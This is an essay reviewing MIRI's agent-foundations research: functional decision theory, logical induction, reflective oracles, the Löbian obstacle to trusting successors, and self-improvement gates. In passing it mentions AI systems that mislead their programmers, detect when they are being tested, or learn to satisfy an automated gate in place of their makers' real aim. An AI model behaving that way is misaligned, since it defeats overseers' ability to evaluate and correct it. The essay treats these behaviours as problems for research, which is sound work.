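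That is a strong answer to the idea that intelligence alone will fix the problem, but it does not show how much harm the faults would do. The blackmail examples require someone who can predict the AI and profit from doing so. A system so far ahead that nobody could threaten it might seldom meet such a person, so the single-system premise makes these examples less worrying. Developers also train today's systems without writing in an explicit decision rule, so it is hard to say whether a given system reasons causally at all.

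MIRI's later explanations depend less on these examples. In *Comment on decision theory*, Rob Bensinger writes that MIRI studied the subject because puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination showed gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning, not because it was trying to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". He argues that developers with those gaps would be "flying blind" when they designed, inspected or repaired a system. He compares the theory to the law of gravity, which looks nothing like building a rocket but makes building one much easier. He also quotes Soares, who describes the AI problem as finding an action that scores highly on a function from actions to how good the universe would be, and who sees decision theory as necessary for choosing the right function.

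Soares and Fallenstein had already given this motive in 2015, when they wrote that their aim was to understand the problem, not to supply practical algorithms. The motive is easier to defend than a prediction that causal reasoners will fall victim to blackmail. It is harder to test, because nobody has yet used a theory of logical counterfactuals to inspect or repair an AI system, as engineers use the law of gravity to build rockets.

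Dai was less hopeful, and in *On the purposes of decision theory research* he doubted that people could solve decision theory definitively in the foreseeable future. Nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and any definition might itself be flawed. He therefore thought a superintelligent AI would need to be able to find and fix such flaws in itself, which means people would have to work out how to make it do philosophy well. One commenter objected that this is circular, because people would need a safe AI to solve the problem and a solution to make the AI safe. Dai replied that he saw no way to avoid leaving some of the work to AI, short of a worldwide agreement to delay AI. He thought people might already be close enough to a good way of doing philosophy for an AI to improve on it, but he did not think the same of their decision theory.

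Dai agrees with the agenda that an AI will not automatically arrive at a good decision theory, but he doubts that researchers can finish one first. He found the subject more tractable than most philosophy, though he accepted that the lack of clear recent progress could count against that view.

### Functional decision theory and what remains open

Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory to academic philosophers in 2017. An agent that follows the theory asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best result. The agent uses Pearl's method, but it changes the point in the graph that represents the function's output, whereas a causal reasoner changes the point that represents the physical act. This also changes everything that depends on the function, including the choices of the agent's copies and accurate predictions of what the agent will do.

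Newcomb's problem is one test of functional decision theory. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Agents who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and those who take both receive $11,000. A causal reasoner takes both, because its choice can't change what is already in the closed box. An evidential reasoner takes only the closed box, but it goes wrong in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. It gives up smoking there because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional decision theorist takes only the closed box and smokes, because the prediction depends on the agent's decision function and the lesion does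 not.

So a single rule can do well on both problems, though the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that no consistent agent could. But somebody has to give the agent the graph of logical links. Pearl showed how to learn causes from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for learning logical links. They call finding one perhaps the theory's largest open problem. It is also the agenda's problem of logical counterfactuals, so the 2017 theory assumes a solution to that problem.

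Proponents of functional decision theory claim that it does at least as well as its rivals on "fair" problems, where payoffs depend on what agents do and not on how they decide. They could not define fairness formally. For example, if someone punishes any agent that acts like a particular functional decision theorist, the payoffs depend only on actions, but that theorist is still singled out.

Philosophers also dispute whether getting rich is the right test. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 and will otherwise cause $1,000,000 of damage. She threatens agents she expects to pay, but mistakenly threatens a fraction ε of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs ε × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better if ε is below 0.1%. A functional decision theorist then refuses even after being threatened, when refusing is certain to cost $1,000,000.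 Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because agents with that policy do better overall. A critic can answer that a policy may be good to have even if following it is irrational once the threat has been made. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that their account is wrong.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) suggests that such advice would seem less absurd if people thought of it as cooperating with their past selves, though the recommendations would stay the same.

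Much is unsettled even among people who broadly accept the approach. In the 2021 discussion *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, MIRI's Abram Demski said nearly everyone who had thought hard about the subject agreed that an agent controls the policy of others who sufficiently resemble it, but he described both updatelessness and the right kind of counterfactual as "live debates". Beckstead, by then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked what "sufficiently resemble" means. For example, he asked how many extra votes a person should expect a candidate to get if that person decides to vote for the candidate. Demski answered with the conditional-probability calculation from the copy dilemma, plus an improvised correction. He would ask how strongly the person's decision correlates with other people's, then adjust the result by ignoring "some" of the relevant information.

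## Reasoning under logical uncertainty

An updateless agent that chooses its policy by searching for proofs needs unlimited computing power. A real agent has to act on conclusions it has had no time to prove, so it needs some way to judge how likely they are.

Soares and Fallenstein introduce the problem using the example of a box with a complicated machine inside. When a ball is dropped into the box, the machine sends it out through one of two chutes. A reasoner may be unsure which chute because it doesn't know which machine is inside, and probability theory handles that kind of uncertainty well. But a reasoner that has the complete plans may be just as unsure because working out what every part will do would take too long, and this is called logical uncertainty.

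*Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*, a LessWrong discussion of the supporting paper, has two more examples. In the first, a poker player who doesn't know an opponent's cards is uncertain about the world, but one who knows the cards and the rules yet can't work out which hands are possible is logically uncertain. The second is a short program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is less than a googol (10¹⁰⁰) symbols long. In 2015 a programmer could understand every line of it without knowing what it would print.

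### Why probability theory leaves no room for doubt

If A implies B, the laws of probability require that P(A) ≤ P(B). *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the claim gets a probability of 0. The sensible guess of about 10% violates the laws of probability in both cases. I. J. Good, who later proposed the intelligence explosion, had recognised the problem by 1950.

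A reasoner can't always resolve logical uncertainty by doing the calculation. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of an agent choosing between two sorting methods, quicksort and mergesort. It could run both on its data to see which is faster, but by then it would have sorted the data twice. It knows that quicksort is usually faster, but probability theory does not explain how to use that knowledge, because it assumes the agent already knows which method is faster on this particular data.

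In 1964 Haim Gaifman worked out what it would mean for probabilities to respect logic completely. Probabilities for sentences are *coherent*, relative to a set of axioms, if they obey three rules:

- P(φ) = 1 if the axioms prove φ.
- P(φ) = 0 if the axioms disprove φ.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) if the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true.

Coherent probabilities amount to a distribution over complete, consistent theories, each of which settles every sentence as true or false. A coherent reasoner can still be unsure about sentences that Peano Arithmetic neither proves nor disproves. But Peano Arithmetic can prove the output of any computation that finishes, so the reasoner is certain where the ball in the box will come out.

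*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no computer program can calculate such probabilities for arithmetic. If a program could, someone could use it to go through all the sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far positive. One of the two choices must work, because their joint probabilities add up to the positive probability of what came before, and a precise enough calculation will find it. The result would be a computable, consistent theory that settles every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

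A program can approach coherent probabilities in the limit by repeatedly revising the probability it assigns to each logical sentence, but nobody can tell at a given moment how close those probabilities are to their limits. Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities useless to finite beings.

### The problem in 2014

Soares and Fallenstein knew that a limited reasoner could only approximate coherence. One suggestion was that it should treat any assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences as possible until it found a contradiction. It would also need a logical prior, a set of starting probabilities that it could refine as it reasoned.

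*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) had shown that there is a prior that agrees with deductive logic, allows learning from evidence, and satisfies a condition of Gaifman's about general statements. Under Gaifman's condition, the probability of Goldbach's conjecture, for example, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is the limit of the probabilities that the first ten cases hold, the first hundred, the first thousand, and so on. A reasoner that keeps checking cases of a true general statement should therefore become more and more certain of it.

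At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that becoming certain of every true statement of Goldbach's type has an unwelcome consequence for any reasoner a computer can approximate. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), if such a reasoner also meets some plausible conditions of coherence, it must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true statements of a more complicated type, usually of the form "For every x there is a y such that…"

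The statement that a certain program stops on every input shows why. If it is false, the program runs for ever on some input. "On that input, the program is still running after n steps, for every n" is a statement of Goldbach's type, so the reasoner becomes certain of it, and the probability it gives to the program always stopping falls to 0. If every true statement that a program always stops ended up with a probability above 1%, people could watch the reasoner's probabilities and eventually separate the programs that always stop from the rest. Logicians have proved that no procedure can do this, even one that may change its verdict on each program any finite number of times.

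So no program can approximate the prior of Hutter and colleagues. Demski and Paul Christiano had each proposed another prior, but Soares and Fallenstein found neither fully satisfactory.

### A market in sentences

Earlier in 2016, MIRI had found two algorithms that each gave a reasoner one desirable property. One learned logical relationships. For example, it could learn to respect the fact that a program's output cannot be both even and odd, even before it could run the program. The other learned frequencies, such as that about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s. The two methods looked very hard to combine.

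Garrabrant and colleagues achieved both by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.75 means a probability of 75%. The reasoner sets new prices every day and has to buy and sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" releases theorems. By day n, for example, it might have released everything Peano Arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

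Suppose a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and that a share in one sentence costs $0.60 while a share in its negation costs $0.50. A trader sells one of each and receives $1.10. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader owes $1 and keeps $0.10, whichever it is. If the prices stay the same and the trader repeats the sale every day, the profit after n days is $0.10 × n, which grows without limit. If the prices were $0.60 and $0.30, the trader would instead buy both shares for $0.90 and collect $1. The two prices must add up to $1 to rule out both kinds of trade.

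Traders can also profit from a reasoner that is slow to learn mathematics. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases a proof on day t, the trader might be down as much as $0.50 × t before then. After that, every share is certain to be worth $1, and the trader gains $0.50 a day forever.

A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings has a lower limit but no upper limit. A value is possible if the holdings would have it under some assignment of "true" and "false" that obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems released so far. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of prices a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster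 than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

Counting every remaining truth assignment matters for sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would only predict which sentences have proofs. If neither a sentence nor its negation had a proof, shares in both would be worthless. In a logical inductor, the two prices still converge to a total of $1.

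To deal with paradoxes, Garrabrant and colleagues also require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below $0.50. Traders should buy if the price is below $0.50 and sell otherwise, so no price seems right. But if orders change continuously, a trader who buys at $0.49 and sells at $0.51 must do neither at some price in between, and the market can use that price. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and each day looks for prices from which the large trader can't profit.

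### What the criterion guarantees

Many useful properties follow from the absence of exploitation. For example, the price of each sentence converges to a limit, because a trader could otherwise keep buying low and selling high. These limiting prices are coherent.

A logical inductor can assign high probability to sentences that are easy to write down but hard to prove. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and running it on input n takes far longer than n days. For each n, running the program would prove the sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". The logical inductor's probability for the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the calculation would take. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying these sentences at a discount and wait for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the logical inductor to the mathematician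 G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest.

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people might want from a logically uncertain reasoner, mostly from earlier literature. It builds in only two, that a computer can carry out the method and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and proves that ten others follow. This is good evidence that the paper captures an important part of what it means to reason well under logical uncertainty. Gaifman's condition is not among the twelve, because Sawin and Demski's result excludes it.

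The algorithm also can't use computing power efficiently or choose which questions are worth thinking about, and any practical reasoner needs to do both. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "ultimately impractical". They were also unsure how well it handles questions such as what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, so the algorithm did not settle the problem of logical counterfactuals.

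The guarantees also apply only in the long run. If a reasoner priced a sentence and its negation at $0.60 and $0.50 for a million days and then corrected itself, the trader's profit would stop at $100,000, which does not count as exploitation. There is also no general formula for how long to wait. With such a formula, a program could calculate the limiting prices to any accuracy, but those prices are coherent, and Mercier and colleagues proved that no program can calculate coherent probabilities. They end their paper by asking for a computable method that "learns *logically*". They do not cite logical induction, which partly answers their request, though their complaint about methods that succeed only in the limit applies to it too.

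Recent work treats logical induction as a starting point. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents it as a next step after programs like FairBot, which cooperate only if they find a proof within their budget. A proof search that runs out of time doesn't show how likely the statement is, whereas a logical inductor always assigns it a probability.

### A reasoner inside the world it models

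Soares and Fallenstein also needed a theory of logical uncertainty for their work on realistic world models. The best account of how to learn about an unknown world was Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor receives a sequence of bits and predicts the next one. Like Soares's brute-force vision program, it treats computer programs as hypotheses and discards those that don't fit the data. A program of length ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If only a 10-bit and a 13-bit program are left, the shorter one has 2³ = 8 times the weight. If they disagree about the next bit, the predictor gives the shorter program's forecast a probability of 8/9. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, extends the method to choosing actions that bring the most reward.

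Both theories put the agent outside its environment. Solomonoff's predictor cannot run on any computer, but all its hypotheses are computer programs, so none of them describes a world that contains the predictor. A scaled-down version has the same problem. If it runs many programs for a million steps each, it needs far more than a million steps in total, so none of those programs has enough steps to simulate it.

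Logical uncertainty matters when the agent's own hardware affects what happens. An agent might need to predict how hot its processor will get if it thinks for another hour, or what another machine simulating it will do. Soares and Fallenstein use the term *naturalized induction* for the problem of learning about a world that contains and runs the learner. To solve it, researchers would have to describe the set of worlds that contain a given agent, decide how much more weight to give the simpler ones, and find a way to score the agent's performance. Scoring the agent by the state of the world also raises the problem of ontology identification, which is how to find the parts of the agent's world model that correspond to the things its goals refer to.

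Soares and Fallenstein thought that naturalized induction was "inherently" a problem of logical uncertainty. An agent that is a small part of the world can't calculate everything its hypotheses imply, even if one of them is exactly right. Logical induction helps with some of this, since a logical inductor learns accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities. But its beliefs are about sentences of mathematics, and researchers would still have to connect these beliefs to a physical world and to choices.

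In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano developed another tool, the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a certain output, even if the program can consult the same device. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. A definite "yes" or "no" would be wrong, so the oracle answers "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability, which makes the program output 1 exactly half the time. With such a device, a predictor can consider hypotheses in which the world contains predictors like itself.

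Recent papers return to this idea. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives an algorithm that constructs a reflective oracle in the limit. The algorithm finds approximately consistent answers to the first k questions, tries to extend them to one more, and backtracks when it can't. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies a related construction to several agents that learn about one another. The predictor depends on the oracle, and the oracle's answers must match what the predictor would compute, so the proof involves finding a consistent pair. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) draws on both MIRI's oracles and logical induction. These papers make it more plausible that a consistent theory of agents inside their world is possible, but an oracle that exists only in the limit is no easier to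 build into a machine than a logical inductor.

### Why reliability was supposed to depend on it

An agent reasons under logical uncertainty whenever it considers what a plan will lead to, what a piece of software will do or what a surprising observation implies. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a highly reliable agent needs trustworthy reasoning of this kind, and that people can't judge whether they have achieved it until they know what such reasoning would be. In their supporting paper, they single out self-modification. An agent about to rewrite itself has access to the new code, so its uncertainty about what that code will do is entirely logical.

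That is a good argument that the reasoning has to be reliable, but a weaker argument that making it reliable requires a theory. For generations, mathematicians weighed the evidence for conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis without a theory of logical uncertainty.

In 2017 Soares discussed the case for such research with Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety. Soares wrote that MIRI often focused on kinds of failure that were easy to foresee, and gave logical uncertainty as an example. He said MIRI studied it because any realistic system would have to reason under logical uncertainty, and people who understood that reasoning would be better able to make sure the system pursued the goals they intended. The work was not motivated by any concrete failure that MIRI thought developers would probably run into without the theory.

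This confused Dewey, because MIRI seemed to him to be "explicitly not using concrete failure modes" to choose its work, rather than focusing on foreseeable failures. MIRI's side replied that it did have specific failures in mind, such as a system that misleads its programmers, or one whose goal matches the intended goal only while the system is weak. It expected a better basic understanding to help with many of these at once, so there was usually no simple match between one open problem and one failure. Dewey said he would think about it further. He had written in his original post that such theories, including one of logical uncertainty, might prove necessary for reliability, but that this looked unlikely.

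MIRI's answer is consistent, but it makes the value of the work hard to measure, because no particular accident would show that developers had needed the theory. Soares hoped the theory would be useful in the way Bayesian justifications are in machine learning, but engineers can't yet use logical induction as a standard like that. A chess programmer can compare a rule of thumb with a complete search of a simple endgame, but no record of a system's past probabilities, however long, could show whether the system is a logical inductor, because a logical inductor may make any finite number of mistakes.

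## How an agent can trust a smarter successor

An agent that designs a smarter agent may be unable to predict what its successor will do, even if it can read every line of the successor's code. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably build a less capable system that improves itself or writes a better one, rather than write a superintelligence directly. A great deal would then depend on how well that system judged its successor.

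They illustrate the difficulty with two military machines. Existing verification methods might show that a smart drone obeys its rules of engagement. Checking an artificial general that runs a whole war would be a different problem, because a general has far more freedom to devise strategies nobody foresaw.

An agent cannot predict everything a smarter agent will do, which Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff named the "Vingean principle" in 2013. The agent therefore has to approve its successor based on general facts about the successor's design.

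People have already done this in one narrow case. Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In GreaterWrong's *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky points out that its programmers decided to run it without knowing what moves it would make. They knew how it searched the game tree, which gave them good reason to believe its moves would tend towards a win.

### Why the work began with proofs

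When MIRI announced the supporting paper in January 2015, it called formal proof the best model of abstract reasoning then available. MIRI did not expect real agents to prove that each of their actions was safe, but it hoped that work on formal proof would lead to insights about more realistic agents.

A proof can cover cases that nobody has listed. For example, someone might prove from a program's code that every number it prints will be even, without knowing which numbers it will print. The formula for expected utility doesn't allow this. To evaluate the action "build this successor", an ideal agent needs the exact probability of every outcome, which it can get only by calculating what the successor would do.

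Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a model of very high confidence, because small risks add up over many successions. If each of 100 successors independently has a 99% chance of keeping the original goal, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Yudkowsky had written of a billion self-modifications. A 90% chance of keeping the goal through all of them requires a risk of about one in ten billion at each step, and no practical amount of testing could establish that the risk is that low.

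Soares and Fallenstein admitted that it might seem premature to study self-improvement before anyone had a general theory of logical uncertainty, since an agent that handled logical uncertainty perfectly would also judge its successors well. But people make mistakes in designing agents, and they considered an agent's judgment of its successors important enough to check separately.

### The Löbian obstacle

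*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the 2013 paper, describes agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most straightforward design cannot approve successors in this way.

Let T be a theory such as Peano Arithmetic, together with a description of the agent's world. The agent carries out an action b only if T proves S(b), the statement that b is safe. The agent is considering a successor that runs on a faster machine but follows the same rule and uses the same T.

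1. Before it builds the successor, the agent needs a proof in T that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. From the successor's code, T proves that the successor will do b only if T proves S(b).
3. The agent cannot predict which action the successor will choose. So it needs T to prove □S(b) → S(b), "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for every action b open to the successor.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove □S(b) → S(b) only if it also proves S(b).
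5. T would therefore have to prove that every one of these actions is safe, including driving off a cliff. If T proves only true statements, it can't do that, and the agent cannot approve its successor in this way.

This problem arises because the agent has to trust proofs it has not seen. If it had already identified an action b, it could avoid the problem by looking for a proof of S(b) itself.

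A short argument shows why self-trust leads to disaster. By a standard trick of logic, there is a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then b is safe". Suppose T proves that it can be trusted about b. Then L can be proved inside T as follows. If L has a proof, T can check that proof, so T proves both L and "T proves L". Together these give a proof that b is safe, and since T can be trusted about b, b is safe. So if T proves L, then b is safe, which is what L says. T has therefore proved L, and since it can check that proof too, it proves that b is safe. The same argument works for any b.

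This rules out reasoning that looks harmless, which Soares and Fallenstein put roughly this way: a successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too.

### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the original theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, because T₁₀₀ includes the assumption that whatever T₉₉ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈. An agent that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor by this method, so the chain ends after at most 100 successions.

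This limit is mild in practice, since the designers could start at level one billion. It is less satisfactory as an account of trust, because an agent can only approve a successor that accepts fewer mathematical assumptions than it does, even if the successor is much faster and more inventive.

Herreshoff found an endless sequence of theories in which each one trusts the next. The construction relies on encoding proofs as whole numbers. Theory number n assumes that whatever theory n + 1 proves is true, unless n encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Peano Arithmetic can check whether any particular n encodes such a proof, so each theory can trust its successor. The theories avoid contradiction because Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that no such n exists, and so cannot rule out that the chain of trust breaks somewhere.

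### The procrastination paradox

Herreshoff's construction, known as Marcello's Waterfall, has a different fault. Suppose a robot's goal is for somebody to press a button, no matter which day. Each day the robot can press the button or leave it to the next day's version of itself, but it may do either only if it can prove that somebody will eventually press the button.

On Monday the robot can argue that Tuesday's version will take only actions that provably lead to someone pressing the button, and that whatever Tuesday's version proves is true. It concludes that it can safely leave the button alone. The same argument works on every later day, so the robot never presses the button, even though each day it has a proof that someone will.

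In the waterfall, the robot's reasoning would be correct if the chain of trust ended on some day, because that day's version would have no later version to rely on and would have to press the button. But the chain never ends. *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on open problems that shares its main title with MIRI's paper, describes the fault as a direct result of the waterfall's trust in itself and names two designs that avoid the fault.

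The Consistency Waterfall weakens what each theory assumes about the next. Each theory assumes only that the next one is consistent, so the next one may still prove falsehoods. Consistency is enough for goals such as "no accident ever happens". If a theory proved this and an accident happened on day 500, the theory could also prove from its description of the world that the accident happened, and would contradict itself. A consistent theory therefore cannot be wrong about this kind of goal. But it can be wrong about "somebody will press the button one day", because no single day can refute that claim. The robot can therefore no longer justify waiting and has to press the button.

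Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other design, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. If κ is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. An agent must prove that its action is safe for κ steps. If its successor follows the same rule, the agent may conclude that the successor will be safe for κ − 1 steps, and adding the agent's own step gives κ. The successor then starts again with κ, so the theories do not get weaker.

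This also prevents procrastination. The robot would have to prove that somebody will press the button within κ steps, whatever κ is. If κ is 0, the robot cannot leave the button to a later version, so a proof that waiting is acceptable would fail. However, an agent never obtains a guarantee about its whole future, only about an unspecified number of steps.

In a 2014 conference paper, Fallenstein and Soares treated the two failures together, using a model in which an agent and its later versions are ordinary parts of the world. Simple approaches either let the agent put off an important task forever or stopped it from justifying even obviously safe changes to itself. Their 2015 paper on Vingean reflection reviewed the partial solutions and presented this work as a study of toy models.

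Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar took the work closer to real software in 2015. They used HOL4, a program that checks proofs, to implement the principle that if its logic proves a statement, the statement is true. They built a model of the logic inside the logic, which required assuming that an extremely large infinite set exists. With an endless series of such assumptions, they could also implement model polymorphism, a relative of the method with κ. Their work shows that a proof checker can handle such reasoning, but self-trust still required extra assumptions, because the outer system must assume more than the system it proves reliable.

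The mathematician Nik Weaver tried to change the concept of trust. In his *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), an agent judges whether statements are "assertible", and it can affirm that everything its own system proves is assertible. Weaver shows that the new rules are consistent by pointing out that they would still hold if every sentence were assertible. This also means that the rules alone cannot exclude "0 = 1", or the claim that a deadly action is safe, from being assertible, which is a weakness.

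### Agents that reason with probabilities

Soares and Fallenstein expected some readers to object that these obstacles arise only in formal logic, whereas real agents would have to reason with probabilities. They replied that many of them carry over to early probabilistic logics "in a straightforward way", and that some of the results already applied to logical uncertainty.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which seems to contradict this reply. The theorem's proof might break down because probabilistic inference can lose certainty. In ordinary logic, proofs of "X" and "X implies Y" give a proof of Y, with no loss of certainty. But an agent that acts on anything it is at least 99% sure of may be 99% sure of both premises and only 98% sure of Y, which is below its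 threshold.

The two claims are compatible because there is more than one obstacle. Christiano, Yudkowsky and others had designed a probabilistic logic in which a reasoner can know its own probabilities to any degree of accuracy short of exactness. As evidence of a further obstacle, Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2014 working paper in which Fallenstein found that an agent using this logic could still put off a task forever. So probabilistic reasoning may let an agent avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem without giving it a good reason to trust its successors.

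The obstacle also affects some models of belief that do not mention formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. In these logics, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and whenever it believes something, it also believes that it does. Once the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, these assumptions are enough to prove Löb's theorem, and the standard logics become inconsistent. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem. The obstacle is therefore not peculiar to Peano Arithmetic, but the standard logics describe ideal reasoners, and no person or neural network believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

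Limiting an agent's computing time would not obviously avoid the problem. The argument with the sentence L takes only a few steps, so an agent that trusted its own proofs might soon find a proof that anything was safe. Nobody has worked out how soon, and *Math for AI safety* lists the question as an open problem: given a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long, how long can the shortest proof of P be?

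Demski and colleagues look for positive results rather than obstacles. They say an agent trusts another if it would not want to change the other agent if given the chance. Their simplest theorem is that an updateless agent, which chooses its whole policy in advance, never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as outcomes depend only on its behavior. But they find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and never has to judge a later self it cannot predict.

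A more realistic agent works out each choice when it comes, which can give it a reason to change itself. In one example, an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice is red with probability q, it expects to get 5q dollars from pressing red and 10(1 − q) dollars from pressing green. It therefore presses red if q is above 2/3, even though pressing green twice would earn it the most, so it could gain by rewriting itself to press green.

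Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind will not prefer to modify itself if it expects no such coordination failures and meets several other conditions. It does not need to know what it will choose later, only that it will follow the same rule. But it must either know in advance how good a later choice will be or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. They also assume that a self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation.

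To make the theorem more realistic, they would like to use logical induction, which sets probabilities the way a market sets prices. This creates a new difficulty, because an updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They have ideas for fixing this but no proof, and they write that such theorems have "a long way to go" before offering much practical advice.

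### When companies train the successors

In the agenda, a machine designs its successor and decides whether to run it. AI companies now train each new model on data, test it and decide for themselves whether to release it. The previous model may help, but it does not write the rules the new one follows, and nobody requires a proof that the new model's actions are safe. The Löbian obstacle in its original form does not arise, because the people who approve the model are not trying to prove that their own theory is sound.

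The Vingean principle still applies to evaluators. Like a parent agent, they cannot list everything a more capable model will do, so they need reasons that cover cases they haven't seen. Demski and colleagues suggest that theorems about people's trust in AI may be even more important than theorems about an AI's trust in its successors. Theorems about successors can help preserve a safety property, while theorems about people's trust can help people work out which properties they want.

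Some current systems are closer to what the agenda describes. In these, a program proposes changes to itself, and an automated gate, such as a set of tests or an AI reviewer, accepts or rejects them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else.

In their basic example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the gate predicts. If the gate accepts it, the replacement outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the replacement outputs 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate is wrong either way. Letting the gate toss coins does not help, even if it may give the wrong answer up to a third of the time.

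This result also comes from self-reference, but it is less of a threat to safety than it sounds. A gate that rejects every proposal never accepts a bad one, and a cautious company can reject more proposals if it accepts slower progress. Most updates also do not contain a copy of their examiner. Moser and colleagues reply that a system that can anticipate the gate will learn to satisfy it instead of its makers' real aim, which they describe as routine in practice. A model that detects when evaluators are testing it creates a milder version of the same problem.

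Guarantees become possible again if the gate runs each proposal for a fixed time and considers a limited number of proposals, but they apply only to the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls. Something similar could happen if each new version did better in the first hour, which the tests cover, and worse afterwards.

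*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Löbian obstacle as a reason not to require a self-improving system to verify itself exactly. It requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That may be enough if people can inspect the system when the period ends and restore an earlier version. It would be much less useful if the system replaced itself many times before anyone could intervene.

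## Specifying goals and correcting mistakes

Passing a goal faithfully from each system to its successor helps people only if the first system's goal was good. Soares and Fallenstein write that a reliable agent that tolerates its makers' errors can still do harm if its goal is wrong. But they also thought a good goal would be useless in a machine that could not reliably pursue it. In 2014 nobody knew how to make a machine pursue even a very simple goal about the physical world as it learned more about that world.

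### A computer told to make diamond

Soares illustrated this with a thought experiment in his 2015 post on MIRI's approach. He asked how to program a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The computer may use any method to make the diamond and take anything apart to get the carbon.

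In his simplified sketch, the program has to do three things:

1. Model the world, by using what its sensors report to improve an internal description of its surroundings.
2. Predict what would happen under each plan it could carry out.
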